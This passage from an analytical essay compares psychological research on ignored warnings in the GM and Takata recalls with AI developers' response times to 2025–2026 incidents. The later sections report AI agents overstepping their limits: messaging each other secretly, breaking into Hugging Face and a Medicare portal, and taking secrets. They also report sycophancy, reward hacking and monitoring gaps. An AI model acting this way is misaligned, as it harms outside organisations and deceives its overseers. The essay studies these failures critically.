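In an experiment reported in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) had students learn that another participant should phone home about some very good or very bad news. The students usually passed on good news in full, but when the news was bad, they tended to mention the call without saying what it was about. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

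Charles Bond and Evan Anderson (1987) later confirmed the effect in *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News*, but found a limit to it. People telling a test-taker his result were slower to report a failure than a success, but only when he could see them. Messengers also risk being disliked for bad news they plainly had no part in causing, as Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu (2019) found in the eleven experiments in *Shooting the Messenger*.

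The effect fits DeGiorgio's failure to say in 2004 that his switch was below specification. It fits the later events less well, because employees did report the bad news and their managers did little about it. In 2012 GM's electrical engineer passed on the probable cause within a day, and several Takata employees protested in writing.

Researchers who study failing software projects call a manager's failure to heed bad news the "deaf effect". In a laboratory experiment by Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, participants playing managers took a warning more seriously when it came from someone they found credible. This may help explain the delay at GM, where the investigator kept looking for an electrical fault after a colleague had pointed to the switch. It explains little about Takata, where the warnings came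 from an engineering manager and a director in the inflator organisation.

### Reading a file from one side

People may also fail to recognize bad news. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave 94 pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. They bargained over a settlement for real money, and both lost money if they failed to agree. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus if the guess was close.

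In half the pairs, the students learned their roles before reading the file. The motorcyclists' guesses averaged $18,555 higher than the drivers', and 28 per cent of these pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, who read the file before learning their roles, the gap was $6,936 and only 6 per cent failed to settle. Everyone had the same file and the same reason to be accurate, which means that much of the disagreement must have arisen while they were reading.

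This experiment is probably the most useful one for understanding the recalls, because the bias it found doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. GM and NHTSA looked at the same test results on GM's trucks, and each chose the comparison inflator that suited its case. An engineer who reads a crash report about his employer's car is in the same position as the students who knew their side first, except that he has been on that side for years.

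The bias can shrink. In a follow-up, *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff told some students about it and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of these pairs, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others, though each group had only about 25 pairs.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to divide research money between two branches of a company. Students who had picked a branch themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students in the other conditions gave about $8–9 million.

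The evidence for this result is mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, found little sign of it among 365 people in seven comparisons, three of which repeated Staw's study. A later review of the literature, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012), found that people persist more when they were responsible for the original decision. If they do, that is a reason to give a reopened case to new people. In 2012, any recall at GM had to start with Product Investigations, which had closed the same case in 2005.

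### Several people know, and nobody acts

In John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talked over an intercom and heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of helping, independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. The victim is then about as well off as with a single listener, so the experiment doesn't quite show that groups fail to act, although people often cite it as evidence that they do.

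Their other well-known experiment, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), more closely resembles a meeting. Smoke came through a vent into a room where students were filling in forms. Seventy-five per cent of the students who were alone reported it. If students in groups of three had each acted independently at that rate, someone would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups, but someone did in only three of eight. The students could see one another, and each apparently took the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless.

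Later evidence on bystanders is also mixed. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis, found that other people's presence reduces helping, but less so when the emergency is clearly dangerous. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

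People in GM's meetings about the stalls faced an ambiguous danger and could watch each other's reactions, much as in the bystander experiments. By mid-2012 the danger was no longer ambiguous, and the people involved were responsible for dealing with it as part of their jobs. The experiments are therefore a better guide to GM's behavior in 2005 than in the 532 days after the torque tests.

### Whether jurors punish a firm for weighing lives against costs

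GM's list of words to avoid, and its employees' habit of taking no notes, suggest that people there believed a written record of risk was dangerous to the firm. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist Viscusi tested part of that belief with 489 people eligible for jury service.

In the main versions of Viscusi's scenario, a carmaker had decided against changing a car's electrical system, which would have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $400 a car. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. Participants read standard jury instructions and chose whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi (2002) added further versions in *Punitive Damages* and tested them on 206 people.

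| What the company did before deciding | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought the risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Weighed cost against lives at $800,000 each | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Weighed cost against lives at $3 million each, NHTSA's figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
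| Did an analysis, and explained that similar ones had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

So the company that put the highest value on its customers' lives received the largest penalty. Viscusi attributes this to jurors treating the company's figure as a starting point and going above it to send a message.

The finding is less solid than the medians suggest. Jurors tend to pick round sums, so a fairly small change in opinion can move a median from $1 million to $10 million. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, notes that the geometric mean, which is less affected by such jumps, was only about one and a half times as high when the company had done an analysis. The effect was also not statistically significant by the usual standard (t = 1.85). ExxonMobil had partly sponsored the research programme, but Feigenson did not hold that against it and thought the jurors'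 higher awards were hard to justify.

The evidence for the explanation in the last row, which seemed to work, is no stronger. The figure fell from 85 to 76 per cent, but if about 100 people read each version, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of two. The two groups also came from separate studies.

Researchers also disagree about why jurors reacted this way. Viscusi attributed it partly to hindsight, because jurors compare a cheap part with a person who has died. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, objected that every participant knew about the deaths, so hindsight could not explain differences between the versions. He thought jurors might hold different values from risk analysts. Feigenson added that "car company, burn deaths, cost-benefit analysis" may have reminded people of the Ford Pinto, whose maker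 became notorious for such a calculation.

More recent work supports MacCoun's suggestion. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), Jaeger gave 1,046 people simple negligence cases that stated the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm and its severity. They did weigh costs, judging a defendant more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost. But they also judged the defendant more harshly as the probability of harm rose, whether or not the precaution was worthwhile. The same was true when the defendant was a company, and a company that does a risk analysis has that probability in its files.

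Real juries are much less severe than Viscusi's participants. Feigenson cites a study of 74 counties in which juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6 per cent of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won. Real jurors deliberate, and they hear the company's side from its own witnesses. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* warns that mock trials without cross-examination can be a weaker guide to real ones. MacCoun thinks simulations of this kind can show that a bias exists, but not how large it is in actual trials.

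### What a firm might conclude about its records

GM had its own experience to draw on. In a 1973 memo, one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, valued 500 deaths a year in fuel fires at $200,000 each and calculated that they cost GM $2.40 for every car on the road. Jennings and Trautman's *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* reports that an in-house lawyer found the memo in 1981 and wrote that Ivey's documents were among the "most harmful and most damaging" GM could ever have to produce. GM at first told courts that the memo was one engineer's private thinking. That defence failed in 1998, when the lawyer's note also came out. The next year a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. A judge later reduced the award.

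A cautious executive could conclude from this that nobody should write such things down. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi reports finding no GM risk analysis of the ignition switch, and suggests that fear of litigation may have helped create a culture in which staff avoided the subject.

But the experiments don't support that conclusion very well. In every version the company refused the repair and people died, so the results show what may happen to a firm that writes down a risk and then accepts it, but not to one that goes on to remove it. Even when the company had done no analysis, 85 per cent of participants awarded punitive damages against it.

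The analysis may also be worth more to the firm than it costs in court. Ivey's memo was harmful partly because he valued a life at what courts paid in compensation. Viscusi repeated the calculation using $7 million per life and far fewer deaths, and found that preventing the fires was worth $77 a car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car, so a better analysis would have shown that the move was worthwhile.

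The same is true of the Cobalt. The extra catch that GM's engineers rejected for the lock would have cost about $530,000 for the cars in the first switch recall, including $179,143 for tooling. At $3 million a life, it was worth adding if it had at least an 18 per cent chance of preventing one death. The engineers never made this calculation because they had already decided that no lives were at stake.

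Viscusi proposes barring plaintiffs from introducing a firm's safety analysis at trial if it followed the government's methods and found that a safety feature wasn't worth the cost. The firm could still introduce the analysis itself. An analysis that found the feature worthwhile would get no protection if the firm had rejected the feature anyway. This rule would give firms less reason to avoid keeping records. It wouldn't have protected GM in 2012, when its records described a defect that the law already required it to report.

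### How much clearer a warning looks afterwards

Hindsight is the main objection to everything the case histories seem to show. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. On average, readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the study in *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*.

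The bias affects memory too. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) had students estimate how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union were. The students later overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Witnesses who told Valukas's team in 2014 what they had thought in 2005 may have made a similar mistake.

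Researchers have also tested for hindsight bias in judgements of companies. In an experiment that Feigenson describes, one group decided whether a railroad could reopen a stretch of mountain track that safety officials had declared hazardous, and a third of them wanted it kept closed. Another group learned that an accident had happened there, and two-thirds wanted to punish the railroad. The comparison is imperfect because the groups answered different questions and, as Feigenson notes, citing Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, their materials differed in other ways.

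Viscusi's own assessment of the Cobalt relies on hindsight, as he acknowledges. He valued the 13 deaths that GM had acknowledged at $9.1 million each, or $118 million in total, and concluded that a recall would have been worth the $100 million that GM had reportedly estimated it would cost in 2007. An analyst in 2007 would have had to predict at least 11 preventable deaths to reach the same conclusion.

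The best protection against hindsight bias is a record made before anyone knew the outcome. GM's files on the switch contain several such records, and the hindsight objection applies to some more than others.

| What the file contained | What people wrote or decided then | How far hindsight undermines the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005: the key turns easily and cars stall | Most engineers see a nuisance; one manager sees a possible safety problem | A good deal, for the airbags; less for the stalls, which one colleague already thought dangerous |
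| 2007–2011: crashes in Accessory or Off, but newer cars seem safe | Sprague suspects the switch, and DeGiorgio denies that it changed | A good deal, since the evidence really did conflict |
| Spring 2012: torque tests on several model years | An engineer names the switch as the probable root cause | Very little |

Hindsight is therefore a strong objection to blaming GM for much of the ten years it took to recognize the defect, but a weak objection to blaming it for the 20-month delay that followed. The objection is weaker still for Takata's test reports, because an executive who removes a bad result before a customer can see it shows that he thought it looked bad at the time.

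Even an old document can mislead, because investigators who knew the outcome chose it. Suppose a carmaker looks into 100 possible faults, two of them deadly, and somebody writes a worried email about each of the deadly faults and each of 20 harmless ones. Anyone who later studies the two disasters will find a clear warning each time. But only 9 per cent of the 22 emails concerned a deadly fault, so a manager who received them all would have been right to think that any one of them was probably a false alarm. Solving this problem requires counting the warnings that came to nothing, not just reading GM's emails in their original words. Nobody has published such a count for GM or Takata.

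### Minutes in a laboratory, years in a company

Most of these experiments took less than an hour, and participants had one chance to speak or act. GM's staff had 532 days, or 76 weeks, before the first formal review. If there had been only a 5 per cent chance each week that somebody would insist on putting the switch on the agenda, the chance of all 76 weeks passing without it would have been 0.95⁷⁶, or about 2 per cent. A momentary reluctance like that of Rosen and Tesser's students can't explain such a long silence by itself. Something must have renewed the reluctance week after week, such as a boss's known wishes, an agreed plan to wait, or a growing fear of explaining the delay so far.

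The participants in the laboratory tasks were mostly strangers with no careers to protect, and nobody had to work the next week with the person they had contradicted. The studies can show that a mechanism exists, but not whether it strengthens or weakens over several years, or how large a part it played at GM. The best evidence on those questions comes from accounts of particular organisations, though these accounts lack a comparison group.

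*Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) is Dennis Gioia's personal account of working as Ford's recall coordinator. He took the job in 1973, when Ford was receiving a few reports of Pintos catching fire after low-speed rear-end collisions. He had many other files open. He had learned to look for a high number of failures and a cause he could trace to a particular part, and the Pinto reports had neither. He saw a burned-out car and was disturbed enough to raise the matter with his colleagues, but he voted with them against recommending a recall. He owned a Pinto at the time and later sold it to his sister.

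Gioia says he was following a script, a routine that lets people handle many similar cases without thinking each one through. His script did not include ethical questions, and he remembers none coming up. By the time he wrote this, he was a professor who taught that Ford had been obliged to recall the car.

Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment gives reason to doubt his memory of what he thought nearly 20 years earlier, and his explanation is also less damaging to him than another might be. Stronger evidence for his account is that he drove the car himself and sold it to his sister, since he is unlikely to have done either if he had thought it was a firetrap. The script he describes also closely resembles how GM's engineers handled the Cobalt's stalls after classifying them as a nuisance.

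Sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which reconstructs NASA's decisions from internal records and interviews. In 1981, engineers began finding damage to the rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up after hot gas escaped through one of those joints. Vaughan calls the process over those years the "normalisation of deviance".

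1. Engineers found damage that the design was not supposed to allow.

2. They studied it and concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety.

3. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the next flight returned safely.

4. When engineers found new damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and no longer with the original design.

People followed the rules at each step and took each safe return as evidence that they had been right. Vaughan read the records in chronological order, partly to avoid judging early decisions by the explosion. But her account covers only one disaster. Engineers in many organisations presumably accept small anomalies that never hurt anyone, and nobody writes books about those cases.

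The pattern fits the years in which GM opened and closed six inquiries into the same stalls, and some of Takata's early explanations, such as the extra wafer it blamed for the rupture in Switzerland. It fits the rest of Takata's conduct poorly. NASA's engineers recorded the damaged seals and reported them to their managers flight after flight, because they had come to think the damage was acceptable. Takata's executives knew their customers would not accept the failures, and removed them from their reports for that reason.

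## How quickly AI developers have acted on their own warnings

In 2025 and 2026, several AI developers published dated accounts of incidents involving their own models. The dates make it possible to compare when each incident happened, when the company found out, when it told the people affected, and when it acted. If nobody at a company has noticed an incident, its monitoring has failed, but any delay after someone notices is mostly the company's choice. It can be unclear when a company noticed, because a few employees may see a warning weeks before the company treats it as an incident.

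### Testers who thought GPT-4o was "slightly off"

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but decided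 to launch it.

The evidence in favour of launching was weaker than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of rating as one measure in user trials. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. The trials were therefore unlikely to reveal this fault, which was a reason to take the testers' vague unease more seriously.

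The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognize the problem in public use and one or two more to remove it.

That is fast, but it covers only the time after the launch. OpenAI hasn't said when the testers raised their misgivings. It weighed them against the other evidence and overruled them, a decision it later called "the wrong call", but it wasn't slow to deal with them. It also promised that such impressions could block a future launch even when the numbers looked good.

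### Three signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through a task over many steps, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

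The dates of OpenAI's response come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent exchanging messages with others, and agents on the internet without permission | Unknown |
| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a cyber evaluation | Let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
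| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement, the day before, that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another security alert | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Evidence connecting the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face the same day |

On July 21, OpenAI told the public about the attack. It had been fairly quick to tell Hugging Face, doing so nine days after the attack began. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, gives a similar figure. But OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing who was responsible.

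OpenAI was slow to act, measured from the first signal. Its staff had seen agents using the internet without permission about 46 days before the intrusion and had the June alert 14 days before the intrusion. The company acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The June 27 decision is the easiest to criticise, but reversing it might not have helped much. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from evaluations OpenAI started on or after July 7, so stopping the June run would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had also not started those later runs. Judging the decision fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts the on-call staff had investigated and rightly dismissed.

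OpenAI has less excuse for resuming the evaluations on July 7. By then its responders had found a serious compromise of an internal service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but agents were back on the internet on July 8. According to the report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know that the agents had a shared message board, or appreciate why it mattered. But an internal team had known about it in May, as had the responders to the June alert. OpenAI treated the compromise as a software fault, but it also needed to investigate what its agents were doing.

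The May signal may have been the most valuable one. The research model behind most of the attack was trained during the weeks when agents had this unauthorised access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods. A response in May could therefore have changed both what the model learned and the environment in which it was later tested.

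Even the delay of five and a half hours on July 19 let agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own systems. On July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. It found and shut down one more version on July 29. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to pause a run, which suggests that neither was clear enough before.

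The broader pause became public on August 18. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The announcement came 29 days after the company connected its agents to Hugging Face, but it is not known when the pause began.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved some non-public data, including aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks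 Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI discovered the access only after the Hugging Face attack, when it began searching billions of past agent runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the later dates, which come from documents the Australian government released in November.

1. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.

2. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, using an inbox for security tips from the public.

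3. On September 11, about 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff read it.

4. On September 15, they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.

5. On September 19, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident.

The email was sent 83 days after the breach if both are dated in Australian time, or 84 days if the breach is dated in American time. The breach went unnoticed for at most 54 of those 83 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least the other 29 without telling the agency.

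The portal stayed online for those 29 days with the weakness that the agent had used, and anyone else could have found it. Services Australia closed the portal five days after the email arrived, even though nobody read it on the first day and the five days included a weekend. If OpenAI had phoned the agency in mid-August, the portal would probably have been offline about a month earlier.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI had been waiting until it knew more. Checking a finding that comes out of billions of runs has some merit, because a false report would waste the agency's time. But in July OpenAI had told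 Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, when its own investigation had barely begun. It may have reported sooner in that case because Hugging Face was dealing with a serious attack, while the Medicare access was two months old and appeared harmless.

The Australian public had to wait longer, and not only because of OpenAI. On September 18 the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government.

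### Anthropic's breaches and Google's

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also learned of its incidents retrospectively, when OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted it to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday, July 23. That day, Anthropic found transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified the organisations on Monday, July 27, though it had not managed to reach one of them when it told the public on July 30.

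Once Anthropic started looking, it acted quickly, stopping the evaluations before it had confirmed any breach. But the evidence had been in its files for up to about three months. The most serious incident involved four runs and several hundred rows of an organisation's data, and in each run the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

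Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the following weeks. On July 30 it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to do what its developers intend. An outside testing environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was offline. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was blaming poor operational security and two alignment problems. Claude had explained away signs that its targets were real, and it had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

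Anthropic's first explanation was reasonable, since the environment had been set up wrongly. But stopping there would have been a serious mistake, because fixing the environment does not fix the model. Anthropic revised its view within about a month, while it was still investigating and preparing for an outside review.

Much less is known about a similar incident at Google. In May 2026 its Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life. Google confirmed the incident in September, after a press report. Anthropic's earliest breach was in April, although the article describes Google's as the first known case of its kind. It is not known when Google found out or when it told the three companies. It may have told them promptly but said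 nothing in public, or it may not have noticed for months. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

### What ended the undetected time

| Case | Event | Company finds out | Those affected are told | First action | Undetected | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | April 24–25, 2025 | April 27 | By May 2 | April 27 | 3 days | 5 days at most |
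| Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 19 (alert), July 20 (connection) | July 20 | July 19 | 8–9 days | A day or less |
| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 (Australian date) | By August 12 | September 10 | Portal offline September 15 | 54 days at most | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic, earliest breach | April 2026, day unknown | July 24 | July 27 | July 23 | 85–114 days | 3 days |
| Google | May 2026, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

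Nobody at Anthropic noticed its earliest breach for at least 85 days, and the company then took three days to give notice. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have found the breach some time before August 12, so it is unclear whether finding it or giving notice took longer. The undetected time ended only when the Hugging Face attack made both companies search their old records, so it does not measure how good either company's monitoring was. A company that never searched would have no undetected time to report, and if the attack had happened in October, the same breaches might have gone unnoticed for three months longer.

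OpenAI and Anthropic both had tools that might have caught these incidents but had not applied them widely enough. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its most advanced models and their main training runs. It later tested the automatic reviewer from its products on runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its defences and now says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had mostly checked a sample of transcripts afterwards.

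Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a breach, and sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If reviewers had read a random 1 per cent of the transcripts, they would have had about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of the six. Reading 10 per cent would have raised the chance to 47 per cent.

Checking every run, however, can produce many false alarms. An automatic monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would have produced about 141 of them alongside the six real breaches, and staff who see that many may start to dismiss real alarms. Something similar happened in Anthropic's training. Its automatic monitors flagged flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises), but human reviewers rejected some of the flags as false positives, so the model kept training in those environments for longer than it should have.

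### Acting before the answer was settled

Developers have also acted on warnings before anyone was harmed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used on earlier models. The company had promised to add these safeguards when a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. It had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out.

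Anthropic and OpenAI each had doubts about a model that their evidence didn't resolve, but they responded in opposite ways. One likely reason is that Anthropic had decided in advance which safeguards a model above the threshold would need, so its staff had a defined precaution to take. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it had mostly used its tests for other misbehaviour to track progress rather than to block launches. However, two decisions by different companies about different risks are weak evidence for this explanation.

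| Precaution | When staff first saw the warning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Unknown | May 2025 |
| Anthropic discards three days of training | February 2026, day unknown | February 2026 |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month | By spring 2026 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic decides against a public release of its Mythos model | Unknown | April 2026 |
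| OpenAI pauses much of its work on Astra | Unknown | August 2026 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Reported September 28, 2026 |

The February decision was probably the quickest. While training its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task as intended. For example, the model was addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Because Anthropic caught the behaviour early, it had to go back only three days, to an earlier version of the model. It then changed the training environments where the model had learned the habit and resumed training.

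The April freeze dealt with a larger backlog. Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than it could check them, and it had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs. The company suspects that this work prevented worse incidents later in the year. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 faulty environments, and in simulations that model attacked outside systems more readily than Anthropic's ordinary models did. This is useful evidence that faulty training can cause such behaviour, but it doesn't show how much difference the freeze made, because training only on faulty environments is much more extreme than ordinary training would have been.

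Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Around then, it said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports.

On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, has a critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. It restricted its own work without waiting for a firm answer. OpenAI later reported that many training and evaluation runs for Astra were still on hold until it could move them into more secure environments, and that it was moving safety work first. The company was also responding to recent incidents. It had connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack 18 days before the August 7 statement, and on July 19 an experimental model from Astra's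 family had used material those agents left behind to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services.

The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is perhaps the most expensive precaution in the table, since OpenAI gave up a planned product. How long OpenAI knew about the test results before deciding is unknown.

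Outsiders can't tell whether most of these cautious decisions were also prompt, because companies usually announce the date of a precaution but not the date of the first evidence behind it. The April freeze may have come long after the first evidence. Anthropic says its checking system was already under strain by spring, and the company had known since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, that reward hacking could go unnoticed until late in training.

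Three of the six precautions concerned releases to the public, but the intrusions of 2026 happened while companies were still training or testing their models. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack, and one of Anthropic's three breaches also involved an internal research model. Delaying a release would not have prevented any of these incidents, but pausing the tests could have, and both companies paused tests afterwards. Reuters reported on August 31 that Anthropic had suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, then resumed them with new safeguards. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August.

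### Who could check the dates

Nearly all these dates come from the companies. The best-documented exception is the Medicare case, where the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. These confirm when OpenAI's email arrived and what officials did next, but not when OpenAI first found the breach or how long it then kept the information to itself.

Hugging Face independently confirms part of the July timeline, because it announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. The outside investigation that OpenAI invited helps less with timing. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their report is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's agents broadly did than of the exact numbers. OpenAI set the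 scope, which covered events from June 26 onward and excluded the May signal and OpenAI's own investigation. Virtually all the transcripts under review dated from July 7 or later, and the investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. So nobody outside the company has verified who knew about the agents' messages in May and June, or why the evaluations resumed on July 7.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

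METR has since called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts first.

A more serious problem is that no developer appears to have published a full list of its warnings. A developer that ignored a worrying test result and had no accident has little reason to publish the result, while one that took a precaution can look responsible by announcing it. The published cases therefore probably include too many cautious decisions and accidents too large to hide, and too few warnings that staff dismissed without consequence.

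More incidents may emerge. In September an Australian official said that OpenAI had just disclosed six others abroad and had promised to publish those that were ready within six business days. The company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If an agent broke into something before then, OpenAI may never find out unless the victim noticed.

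## How far the car cases apply to AI developers

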